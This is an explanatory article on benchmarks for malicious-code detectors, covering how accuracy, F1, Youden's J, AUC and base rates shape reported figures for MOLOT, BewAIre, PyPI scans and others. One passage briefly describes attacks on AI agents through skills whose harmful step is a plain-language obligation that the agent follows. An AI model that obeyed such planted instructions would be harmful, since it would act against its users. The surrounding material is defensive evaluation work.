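# Malicious-code detection benchmarks: how to read accuracy figures for guard models and frontier models

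## What malicious-code detectors are and what they judge

A malicious-code detector is a program that assesses whether a piece of code, or a request for code, serves a harmful purpose. Companies run detectors on the software packages their developers install, the scripts that load in their customers' browsers, the changes contributors propose to a codebase, and the inputs and outputs of AI coding assistants. Older detectors match code against hand-written rules. Newer ones often use language models, either small ones trained for the job or large general ones given the code along with instructions. Researchers and vendors measure detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of samples that people have labelled, and publish the results as percentages.

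Buyers usually see those results as a single number, such as "98% accurate", where accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct. The monitoring and security company Datadog has published such a figure for BewAIre, its detector for malicious pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, reports that a redesign raised BewAIre's accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% on 690 test changes, mainly because false alarms fell from 17 to 0.

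An accuracy of 99.86% on 690 changes means 689 correct verdicts and one error. Since there were no false alarms, the error must have been an attack that the system passed as harmless. Whether one miss is a good result depends on how many of the 690 changes were attacks, which Datadog does not report. The system would have missed about 0.33% of the attacks if there were 300, but 10% if there were only 10. The accuracy figure also covers only pull requests. For whole packages, the same engineers report a different measure, the share of confirmed malicious packages that the system caught, which was 95.5%.

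### Four things a detector may judge

Sometimes a detector judges a request, such as one asking a language model to write ransomware. No code exists yet, so the detector can judge only the wording. Building a test set for this task requires deciding which requests count. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) separates prompts that ask for a working program from prompts that ask for information in prose, and *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) provides 1,554 prompts of the first type across 27 malware categories.

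Code that a model writes in reply to a request needs to be judged separately, because a harmless request can produce malicious code. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) paired ordinary developer-style prompts with the malicious code that models had produced in response, and ran a detector on each. A detector that screened only the prompts would correctly pass them, because the harmful content, such as a scam website's address, is only in the code.

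Third-party code is the largest category in practice. It includes packages from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that npm runs a package's installation scripts automatically, with the user's full privileges, before the developer has called any of its code. Third-party code also includes web scripts. Cloudflare (2026), which sits between websites and their visitors, assesses 3.5 billion of them a day. Agent skills, another kind of third-party code, are bundles of written instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to carry out a task. The harmful part of a skill need not be code. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes attacks whose harmful step is a plausible-looking prerequisite, or an obligation in plain language that the agent then follows.

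Finally, some detectors judge compiled binaries, the machine code that a computer executes, which usually lacks the comments and variable names that help a reader of source code. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that runs decompilers to reconstruct something like readable code from the binary. A language model then summarises the functions one by one and assembles the evidence for a verdict.

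A detector's score on one of these objects is weak evidence of how well it would judge the others. A detector that recognises requests for spyware may never have processed a 5,000-line package, and a package scanner is not designed to judge a written request for a keylogger.

### Malicious, vulnerable and dual-use code

The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, lists embedded malicious code as entry CWE-506. The entry mentions Trojan horses, trapdoors, time bombs and logic bombs. It describes, in general, a program that performs a useful service while exploiting its user's rights in ways the user does not intend. Vulnerable code, by contrast, contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit. For example, a web form that pastes a visitor's input straight into a database query may expose every record in the database, even though the programmer meant no harm.

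Detecting vulnerabilities and detecting malicious code require different evidence. A researcher can often prove that a vulnerability exists by building an attack that works. AWS's *The state of AI for security* makes this point about offensive testing generally, since an exploit either works or fails. Proving that code is safe is harder. There is no comparable test for malice. Microsoft's engineers write that malware classification has no automatic check of correctness, so experts make the final judgment, and that many behaviours, such as protection against reverse engineering, appear in both harmful and harmless software.

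Vendors nevertheless sell the two together. Datadog's *Malicious PR protection* page offers one product that scans for known vulnerabilities and for malicious intent. Benchmarks also differ in which tools they include. *MalSkillBench* tested Snyk Agent Scan as a detector of malicious skills and found that it caught 28.7% of them. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) left the same tool out of its comparison on the grounds that it focuses on vulnerability analysis or on prompt injection (text that hijacks an AI system's instructions). If that description is right, the 28.7% is a poor guide to how well the tool does its intended job.

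Dual-use code is even harder to classify. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, use programs that steal passwords and open remote connections. Whether such a program does harm depends on who runs it and with whose permission, and neither fact is in the code. Doutre and colleagues count penetration tests and bug-bounty work among BewAIre's useful detections, along with real attacks. Another company might count the same alerts as false alarms, which would lower the measured accuracy of the same detector.

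### A backup script

Suppose a script on a developer's laptop runs every night, packs the folder that holds her login keys into an archive and sends the archive to a server over an encrypted connection. The same function calls could be a backup, if she set up the script herself and owns the server, or credential theft, if the script arrived inside a package advertised as a date formatter and the server belongs to a stranger.

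Guo and colleagues call this problem the gap between capability and intent. Capability is what a function makes possible, and intent is the purpose it serves. For example, the function that lets a JavaScript package run system commands can start a routine build script or give an intruder remote control. They found credential theft especially hard to identify for detectors that rely on measured features of the code, because legitimate login libraries use the same functions as malicious code.

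The same difficulty arises with ordinary software. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that three well-known scanners all flagged a harmless Python package, gen_wrappers, mainly because it contained links that matched a rule for suspicious addresses. *MalTotal* (2026) presents a detector that extracts the suspicious parts of a repository and passes them to a language model. It attributes some of the detector's false alarms to system-administration and test-automation code that builds and runs commands at run time. A reviewer judging the backup script would want to know who owns the server, what the package claims to do, and whether the user asked for any of it. The kinds of detector differ largely in how much of that information they receive.

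### The kinds of detector and what they return

A rule-based scanner compares code with handwritten patterns. The rules that the security company Apiiro released in 2025, described in Help Net Security's *PRevent*, detect deliberately unreadable source code and code that a program executes only once it is already running. Other scanners apply their rules to a package's behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. Scanners output a list of alerts, typically with the rule and the location, and somebody has to decide how many alerts are enough to classify a package as malicious. *MalTotal* required only a single alert from the scanner GuardDog, whereas Application Inspector had to report both high severity and high confidence.

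What a scanner flags depends heavily on how much evidence its rules require. Guo and colleagues ran the scanner Packj in a mode that flags any package calling one of 56 sensitive functions. It caught 98.69% of the malicious packages but also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless ones. The scanner GENIE has a much stricter rule for data theft, which requires at least three different pieces of system information to flow to the same web destination. GENIE's alerts were almost always right, but it missed more than half the malware. Packj would almost certainly flag the backup script. GENIE's data-theft rule would not flag a script that sent off a single key file, whether the laptop's owner or a thief wrote it.

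A specialised classifier replaces the written rules with a model trained on labelled examples. *MOLOT System Card* (Lopatkin, Mitrofanov and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Python and JavaScript packages. MOLOT first maps which functions in a file call which others. It then turns each chain of calls into a line of text that lists the activities in order (file access, network call, start of a new process), and a small language model uses that text to label the file malicious or benign. If it labels any file malicious, the whole package counts as malicious. MOLOT also lists the calls that contributed most to a malicious verdict, with file and line number, so that an engineer can check them. The backup and the theft would produce nearly the same chain. MOLOT keeps some literal values from the code, so the text may include the server's address, but it cannot include the developer's permission.

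Guard models are specialised classifiers that check users' messages to another AI system, or that system's replies, against a written policy. The operator supplies the policy, which lists categories of forbidden content. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, which requires the first line of the answer to read "safe" or "unsafe" and, if it is "unsafe", a second line to name the violated categories. Malware is usually one category among many. *Scam2Prompt* used a guard model whose policy already had a malware category and added another for scam websites. Unlike MOLOT's output, an answer in this format does not point to a line of code.

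The fourth approach is to give a frontier model, one of the leading general-purpose language models, the code and a question about it. Depending on the prompt, the model can answer with a yes or no, a score, or a written explanation. The evidence so far often comes from weaker models. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, and the only proprietary one was GPT-4.1, which was well behind the frontier by then. The study found that the models caught most malicious packages but frequently flagged safe ones.

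A detector's design can affect its accuracy as much as the model it uses. Guo and colleagues compared two detectors that both use GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which they rebuilt from its published description, has the model judge the code on its own and then challenge its own conclusions. It caught 44.41% of malicious packages. IntelGuard, which first retrieves similar examples of known malware for comparison, caught 93.82%. The claim "GPT-4.1 mini detects 44% of malicious packages" would therefore describe SocketAI's design at least as much as the model.

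With tools, the model can also collect evidence that isn't in the code. BewAIre's second stage can look up a contributor's history, read other files and check whether a dependency's name imitates a popular one. In one real attack, it found that the author's account was seven days old and had no followers. This kind of information is at least part of what is needed to judge the backup script.

Products mix these approaches. Cisco's Skill Scanner combines signatures, code analysis and an optional language model, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* tests it with and without the model as two detectors. Datadog and Cloudflare each use a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and one that needs more reviews only what the first flags.

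### From verdicts to percentages

Whatever a detector returns, an evaluator reduces it to yes or no before counting. Take a made-up test of 100 packages, 20 of them malicious. A yes/no test has four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless | 4 (false positives) | 76 (true negatives) | 80 |

Recall, which vendors often call the detection rate, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 18 of 22, or 82%.

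Readers easily confuse the last two, since both concern false alarms. The same four mistakes are 5% of the harmless packages but 18% of the alerts, and an analyst working through the alerts will see the 18% rate. Precision also doesn't indicate recall. On nearly 4,000 difficult files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify, Project Ire had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.26, so most of its alerts were right but it missed roughly three quarters of the malware.

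The base rate is the share of all scanned items that are malicious, 20 of 100 in the example. It is much lower in real streams. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for each malicious one, a base rate of 1.4%. Recall and the false-positive rate each use only one row of the table, so a change in the base rate does not by itself alter them. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the base rate, as Bayes' rule describes.

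The threshold is the score above which a detector flags an item. Suppose the engineers in the example lower it, and the detector now flags 19 of the 20 malicious packages and 12 of the 80 harmless ones. With the same model and packages, recall rises to 95%, the false-positive rate triples to 15%, and precision falls to 61%. SocketAI's recall was low partly because its threshold was 0.5 and the language model tended to give genuine malware scores below that. A prompted model that answers only "malicious" or "benign" has no score to adjust, but its operators can make the instructions stricter. *MalTotal* predicts that this would have much the same effect, catching more attacks but raising more false alarms on legitimate code.

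## How one detector produces several accuracy figures

Recall and the false-positive rate together describe a yes/no detector at a given threshold. Vendors and researchers often publish a single number instead, which they can calculate in several ways. In an invented example, detector A catches 95% of malicious packages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, while detector B catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1%. On a balanced test set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless packages, A would miss 50 malicious packages and raise 20 false alarms, while B would miss 200 and raise one.

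| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 89.95% |
| F1 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| Youden's J | 0.930 | 0.799 |

A is ahead on all three summary measures, even though it raises 20 times as many false alarms.

### Accuracy, F1 and Youden's J

With TP, TN, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, the formula for accuracy is:

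accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

A miss and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, so readers can't tell from the figure which kind of error a detector makes. Accuracy also depends on the mix of the test set. On a balanced set, a detector's accuracy is the average of its recall and the share of harmless items it passes. For A, these are 95% and 98%, so its accuracy is 96.5%. On a set with one malicious package in every 100, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

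F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of the two is low. It simplifies to:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out that their number can change arbitrarily without changing the score, though it accepts F1 for people who care about only one class. This omission is easy to overlook on a balanced set, where a useless program that flags every item has 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 0.667, which looks like the score of a mediocre detector.

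*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners of AI model files, some of which can run hidden code when a user loads them. The researchers grouped renamed copies of the same file into families and counted each family once. One scanner, Fickling, gave a verdict on 110 labelled families and flagged all of them, 60 malicious and 50 harmless. Its F1 was 0.71, and a reader could not tell from that score alone that it had flagged everything. Fickling may still have worked as designed, because the harmless files contained constructs that could have executed code. The researchers counted those warnings as false alarms because these particular files did no harm.

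Youden's J, which Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests, does reveal it:

J = recall − false-positive rate

A perfect detector has a J of 1. A detector that flags harmless items as often as malicious ones has a J of 0, as Fickling does on those 110 families. J doesn't depend on the proportion of malicious items in the test set, because it is calculated from the rates at which the detector flags malicious and harmless items, and neither rate depends on that proportion.

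In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using J, or the equivalent (J + 1) / 2, to choose classifiers for measuring how often AI models break rules. They reason that if a share x of items is malicious, the detector flags a share equal to recall × x plus the false-positive rate × (1 − x), so when x rises, the flagged share rises by J times as much. With detector A, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of malicious packages would raise the flagged share by 9.3 points.

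The choice of measure can change which detector wins. In an example from Collot and colleagues, two classifiers judged 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke the rules. The first caught 63 and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second has higher accuracy and F1, but the first has a higher J. Collot and colleagues call the first the better choice, which fits their aim of comparing violation rates between models. A security team that has to investigate every alert might accept 16 more misses to avoid 64 false alarms.

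J cannot settle that question because it weights a percentage point of recall the same as a percentage point of false positives. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, a paper on medical tests, cites the view that J is a suitable summary when the two kinds of error are similarly harmful. J ranks A above B no matter how few of the packages are attacks or how long each false alarm takes to investigate.

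### Area under the curve

Accuracy, F1 and J all require a threshold, and a detector that returns scores can have many. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, tuned their detector of malicious Python packages to a false-positive rate of 0.1% for the maintainers of PyPI and to 10% for a company's security team. An evaluator who wants to avoid choosing can plot recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUC) is:

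AUC = ∫ recall d(false-positive rate), from 0 to 1

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A working detector depends on a threshold, but the AUC does not, which is why *MeLeMaD* (2025), a paper describing a malware detector, calls it highly suitable for this field. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) explains that the AUC combines results over a whole range of thresholds. For malware, most of that range is irrelevant, because no company would run a scanner that flags 40% of harmless files. False-positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the width of the plot, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. A detector that caught no malware at false-positive rates below 1%, and all of it at higher rates, would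 have an AUC of 0.99.

A malware detector can have a high AUC and still miss much of the malware at a low false-positive rate. The baseline classifier in *EMBER2024* (2025) has both a high AUC, 0.9949, and high recall, catching 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) compares several detectors that read a text description of each Windows program. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its main detector, S1Mal, caught 59.15% of malware with an AUC of 0.9946. A simpler version caught 46.59% with an AUC of 0.9943. Another comparison model had a slightly higher AUC than either, 0.9956, but caught no more than 46.59%.

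These recall figures are rough. The test has 6,126 harmless files, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows six false alarms, and recall depends on the few harmless files with the highest scores. The comparison is still a good reason not to choose between detectors by the third decimal place of their AUC.

The AUC also doesn't show how a shift in scores affects results at a fixed threshold. To fit the simpler version onto a laptop, Basciano and colleagues compressed the underlying language model and shortened its input. On about 1,000 test files, the AUC fell only from 0.9922 to 0.9827, but at the unchanged threshold recall dropped from 90.33% to 52.19% and the false-positive rate fell from 1.94% to 0.22%. The detector still ranked the files fairly well, but its scores had moved towards "benign", which made the old threshold far too strict.

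### Six F1 scores for MOLOT

Even with one measure and one model, the published figure depends on what the evaluator counts. MOLOT, the commercial classifier from Positive Technologies that reads chains of function calls, is a good example because its system card of June 2026 has unusually full tables. For Python alone, Lopatkin and colleagues report six F1 scores for the final design:

| Python test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
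|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, classifier alone | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.926 |
| Packages, whole pipeline | 0.924 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Packages, whole pipeline, public subset | 0.896 | 0.865 | 0.880 |
| Files, classifier alone | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.889 |
| Files, whole pipeline | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.818 |
| Files, whole pipeline, public subset | 0.849 | 0.675 | 0.752 |

A version of this model trained only on Python scored 0.937 on packages, so using one model for both languages lowered the score by about a point. The older design that the engineers started from scored 0.97, but its input included file and function names, which partly revealed the answer.

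**Classifier alone and whole pipeline.** MOLOT's language model can classify a file only if the earlier stages have extracted a sequence of activities from it. They extracted one from 11,502 of the 41,579 Python files in the validation set, and the "classifier alone" rows count only those files. In use, MOLOT labels every other file benign without running the model on it. Most of these files are presumably harmless and count as true negatives, which don't affect F1, but the malicious ones count as misses. If both rows are drawn from the same validation files, the drop in recall from 0.904 to 0.791 implies that roughly 180 malicious files had no extracted sequence.

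Lopatkin and colleagues give this explanation for the lost recall, and it accounts for most of the fall in F1 from 0.889 to 0.818. It cannot explain why precision also fell, from 0.875 to 0.846. MOLOT never flags a file that it automatically labels benign, so adding such files should not change precision. Something else must have differed between the two evaluations, and the system card does not identify it.

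Moving from the classifier to the whole pipeline lowered F1 by seven points on files but only 0.3 points on packages. The reason is probably that MOLOT labels a package malicious if it flags any file in it. MOLOT judges files separately because a large package would not fit into its model's input. If it misses a malicious file, it still classifies the package correctly as long as it flags another file in the package, even a harmless one.

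Other detectors use the same rule. According to *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026), IntelGuard labels a package malicious if it finds one malicious slice of code, and SocketAI does so if it finds one malicious file.

The same rule makes errors more likely on harmless packages, because each additional file is another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, independently, it would flag about 39% of harmless packages with 50 files. Real errors tend to cluster, which weakens the effect, but MOLOT still wrongly flagged 1.9% of files and 9.24% of packages in a live pilot. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports the same accumulation in a related task, checking an AI coding agent's actions against 23 rules. One model had a false-positive rate of 2.49% per rule and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions.

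A buyer who blocks whole packages needs the package-level figures, while an analyst who has to find the harmful lines cares more about the file-level ones.

**Full set and public subset.** Positive Technologies keeps its full validation set private but has released a balanced subset with 400 packages per language. MOLOT scores clearly lower on the subset than on the full set, with 0.880 for Python packages and 0.752 for Python files.

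Package precision fell partly because the subset has a larger share of harmless packages, which means more false alarms for each correct detection. Malicious packages make up 50% of the subset, against 57% of the full Python set as the system card describes it. That difference doesn't affect recall, but package recall also fell, from 0.923 to 0.865. A random draw of 200 malicious packages from a set where MOLOT catches 92.3% should give about 185 detections, plus or minus four, but the reported recall corresponds to 173.

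Results from the rule-based scanner bandit4mal make chance an even less likely explanation. It caught 66.9% of malicious Python packages in the full set and 88.5% in the subset. The subset was much easier for bandit4mal but harder for the other detector, which suggests that it contains a different selection of attacks or that the evaluators ran the tools differently.

The public F1 scores for Python and JavaScript are below the full set's confidence intervals, although the system card states that the public results stay within them. For Python, the full-set intervals are 0.911 to 0.935 for packages and 0.794 to 0.843 for files. To calculate the intervals, Lopatkin and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of packages from the test set, with replacement, and computed the scores for each. Each interval contains the middle 95% of the results. For the file-level scores, they drew whole packages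 with all their files, because the detector is likely to get files by the same author right or wrong together. The intervals cover only random variation in sampling from one collection, so they don't indicate how the detector would do on a collection that somebody chose differently.

It is also unclear what the full set contains. The system card's description of the data lists 1,779 Python packages, but the results table has 1,579. For JavaScript, the numbers are 2,585 and 1,004. Since only 910 of those 2,585 packages were harmless, the JavaScript results must leave out at least 671 malicious ones. The card does not explain either difference. The file counts for MOLOT are the same in the description and the table.

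Positive Technologies announced that MOLOT detects malicious code "15% more accurately than classic rules" and leads open-source alternatives by up to 30 percentage points on some tests, but did not name the measure. The 15% figure would fit the F1 scores for JavaScript packages, where MOLOT leads the best open-source tool, Microsoft's OSSGadget, by about 15 points (0.935 to 0.787). On Python files, the same comparison gives a lead of 56 points.

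On the public Python packages, the three open-source tools compared with MOLOT had F1 scores between 0.614 and 0.654, slightly below the 0.667 that a program would get by flagging every package. MOLOT scored well above them, but a good part of its lead is due to how poorly rule-based scanners score when any alert counts as a verdict of "malicious".

### Items without a verdict

MOLOT labels a file benign when it cannot extract a sequence from it. Other scanners report that they could not finish, and the evaluator has to decide how to treat the unfinished items. If the evaluator drops them, a detector can get a perfect score on the rest.

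ModelScan, another of the three scanners of AI model files that Lan and colleagues tested, reached a verdict on 67 (22 malicious and 45 harmless) of 135 labelled families. All 67 verdicts were correct, so its precision, recall and F1 on those families were 100%. It reached no verdict on the other 48 malicious and 20 harmless families. Lan and colleagues recommend publishing the share of items decided, here 49.6%, next to the F1.

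The same scanner output gives different accuracy figures depending on what the user does with files that get no verdict. A company that lets them through would have caught 22 of the 70 malicious families, for a recall of 31% and an F1 of 0.48. A company that blocks them would have stopped all 70, but also 20 of the 65 harmless families, for an F1 of 0.88.

Scanning could flag the undecided malicious files. Fickling and ModelAudit, the third scanner, both flagged all 48 families. But ModelAudit also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless families, so its result on the 48 is weak evidence that it can tell malicious files from harmless ones. All the files were synthetic, and the shares could be quite different for files from a public repository.

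Excluding items can also make a false-positive rate look low. Basciano and colleagues gave no score to 1,001 of their 11,830 test files because one analysis tool produced no record for them. Of these unscored files, 971 were harmless. S1Mal's reported false-positive rate of 1.45% covers only the scored files. A company that let the unscored files through would lose about half a percentage point of recall, while one that blocked them would block about 15% of all the harmless files in the test.

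## Why most alerts can be false when attacks are rare

On the balanced test set of 2,000 packages in the previous section, 98% of detector A's alerts and 99.9% of detector B's were correct. If only one package in 1,000 is malicious, the same detectors' figures fall to about 4.5% and 44%.

### The precision formula

Let r be the recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate. In a stream of N packages, bN are malicious, and the detector flags r × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f × (1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts cancels out N:

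precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

For a million packages with a base rate of one in 1,000, the two detectors compare as follows:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Malicious packages missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless packages flagged | 19,980 | 999 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 44% |

A has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of only 2%, but the false-positive rate applies to benign packages, which outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1. About half of a detector's alerts are correct when its false-positive rate equals its recall times the base rate. For A, that would be 0.095%, roughly a twentieth of its actual rate. Catching every malicious package would raise A's precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%, whereas cutting its false-positive rate tenfold would raise it to 32%.

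A is still useful with a precision of 4.5%. A package it flags is 45 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, and a reviewer can find 950 attacks by checking about 21,000 packages instead of a million.

When attacks are rare, a detector's "harmless" verdicts also look impressive. Of the packages that detector A passes, 99.99% are harmless, but 99.9% of all packages in the stream are harmless before any screening.

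### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

People tend to ignore the base rate, or how common a condition is, when they judge what a positive result means. This error is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the idea to systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. It begins with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

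Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% would only reduce that share to 58%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% would be real.

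These inputs were assumptions, and Axelsson called for measurements to replace them. In a longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he also considered how many false alarms a person would tolerate. He knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

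### How rare malicious packages are on npm and PyPI

For package registries, the base rate depends partly on what counts as an item. A PyPI project can have many releases, and a release can contain several files. PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects, 3.9 million new files and 2,000 processed malware reports for the year. Sonatype, which sells software supply-chain security tools, counted 1.54 million new releases on PyPI and 11.18 million on npm in its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026).

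Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* reports more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025 across npm, PyPI and three other registries. Sonatype counted 21,764 in the first quarter of 2026, with 75% on npm (Sonatype, 2026) and 18% on PyPI (Crowdfund Insider, *Sonatype IDs 21,764 Open Source Malware Packages in Q1*, 2026).

The table combines these counts into rough base rates and shows the precision that A and B would have at each.

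| Registry and period | Malicious items | All items | Base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI 2025, new projects | 2,000 reports | 130,000 | 1 in 65 | 43% | 93% |
| PyPI 2025, releases | 2,000 reports | 1.54 million | 1 in 770 | 6% | 51% |
| PyPI 2025, files | 2,000 reports | 3.9 million | 1 in 1,950 | 2% | 29% |
| PyPI early 2026, releases | 3,900 | 385,000 | 1 in 98 | 33% | 89% |
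| npm 2025, releases | up to 454,600 | 11.18 million | up to 1 in 25 | up to 67% | up to 97% |
| npm early 2026, releases | 16,300 | 2.8 million | 1 in 170 | 22% | 82% |

In the 2025 PyPI rows, each malware report counts as one malicious item, although a report may be wrong or cover several packages. The 2025 npm row is an upper limit because it includes Sonatype's whole count as if it were all from npm. The 2026 rows are based on the assumption that developers published releases at the same pace as in 2025.

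One campaign can change the base rate for months. Self-replicating malware added 171,740 malicious packages to npm in 2025, according to Sonatype, and SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* (2026) mentions a single account that published more than 150,000 in days. A detector that recognises such a campaign will have very high precision while it lasts, but its precision will drop after the campaign ends.

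The counts also vary widely by source. AWS (2026) lists 188,538 malicious packages that its Amazon Inspector service had identified on npm by May 2026, but 12 on PyPI. That same month, OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) listed 146,237 threat records for npm and 10,940 for PyPI. Coverage of Sonatype's quarterly figures is also inconsistent. Crowdfund Insider gives npm's total as 46 malicious packages a day, or about 4,100 in the quarter, while a 75% share of 21,764 would be about 16,300.

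### Precision in live scans of PyPI

PyPI began a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and ended it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to Montaruli and colleagues. They ran their own detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day, it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms, so about 53% of its alerts were correct. Roughly one package in 1,000 was a confirmed attack, though the true base rate is higher if the detector missed any. The invented detector B, which has the same false-positive rate, has a similar precision of 44% at a base rate of one in 1,000.

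Other detectors have done better at similar base rates. *MalGuard* (2025) reports a scan of 64,348 packages collected from PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. The scan raised 144 alerts, of which 113 were confirmed, for a precision of 78%. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test demos that used suspicious functions without doing anything harmful, and the other six were pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages.

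Lopatkin and colleagues don't run the code they scan, but *PyFEX* (2026) presents a detector that explores the paths a program could take when it runs and uses a language model to judge the resulting trace. The detector flagged 222 packages in 90 days on the live PyPI stream, and the researchers confirmed 212 as malicious, a precision of 95%. If it scanned as many packages a day as Montaruli and colleagues did, its false-positive rate was about 1 in 22,000.

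Even when attacks are rare, a detector can keep its precision high if its false-positive rate is well below the base rate, which on PyPI means well below 0.1%.

These scans tell us much less about recall, because researchers mostly check what a detector flags. *PyFEX* did compare its results with PyPI's own removals and found that the detector had missed some tools for guessing passwords and enumerating targets. The three detectors each found between two and three malicious packages a day. PyPI's malware reports for 2025 averaged more than five a day, and Sonatype's figures for early 2026 imply about 43. The periods differ, and Sonatype may define a malicious package more broadly, but the detectors may also have missed a large share of the attacks.

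### MOLOT's two-month pilot

Positive Technologies tested MOLOT on the npm and PyPI packages that its own developers requested. Over two months, MOLOT scanned 2,672 packages and flagged 9.24% of them, or about 247. Security experts reviewed all the flagged packages and found that every one was harmless.

The false-positive rate on MOLOT's public benchmark almost exactly matches this one. Lopatkin and colleagues report only precision and recall, but the false-positive rate can be calculated from them because the benchmark has 200 malicious and 200 harmless packages for each language. For Python, a recall of 0.865 means 173 correct alerts. A precision of 0.896 then gives 193 alerts in total, so 20 were false, or 10% of the harmless packages. For JavaScript, a recall of 0.885 and a precision of 0.912 give 177 correct alerts out of 194, so 17 were false, or 8.5% of the harmless packages.

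Across both languages, MOLOT wrongly flagged 37 of 400 harmless packages, or 9.25%. The near-perfect match with the pilot is partly luck, since a sample of 400 has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Another possible reason is that the harmless packages in MOLOT's dataset were among the most downloaded on each registry, and a company's developers probably request many of the same ones.

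Precision, by contrast, fell from about 90% on the benchmark to zero in the pilot. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the pilot stream would have contained two or three malicious packages, and the formula gives MOLOT a precision of about 1%, close to the pilot result. The stream may have contained none, in which case any detector's alerts would all have been false. The pilot therefore shows how many false alarms to expect from MOLOT, but little about how well it catches attacks.

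Lopatkin and colleagues conclude that this rate did not significantly burden reviewers, and 247 false alarms in two months is about four a day. At the same rate, MOLOT would raise about 2,800 false alarms a day on the whole of npm, where developers published an average of about 30,600 releases a day in 2025. That would be much harder to handle. Lopatkin and colleagues say that MOLOT is not ready for this many releases, but the reason they give is its speed, not its false alarms.

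A detector's false-positive rate in use can differ from the rate its threshold was set for. Montaruli and colleagues also tested their detector on 1,596 packages used by a multinational software company, with a threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate. It averaged 1.24 false alarms a day over 37 days, or about 46 in total. If it scanned each package once, it wrongly flagged 2.9% of them, less than a third of the intended rate.

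### Cloudflare's two sets of figures

Cloudflare classifies web scripts with a graph neural network, a model that learns from the structure of the code. In *How Cloudflare’s client-side security made the npm supply chain attack a non-event* (2025), Anant, Cejuela and colleagues reported that the network had a precision of 98% and a recall of 90%. They expected about two false positives a second if the network flagged 0.3% of the roughly 40,000 scripts Cloudflare was assessing each second.

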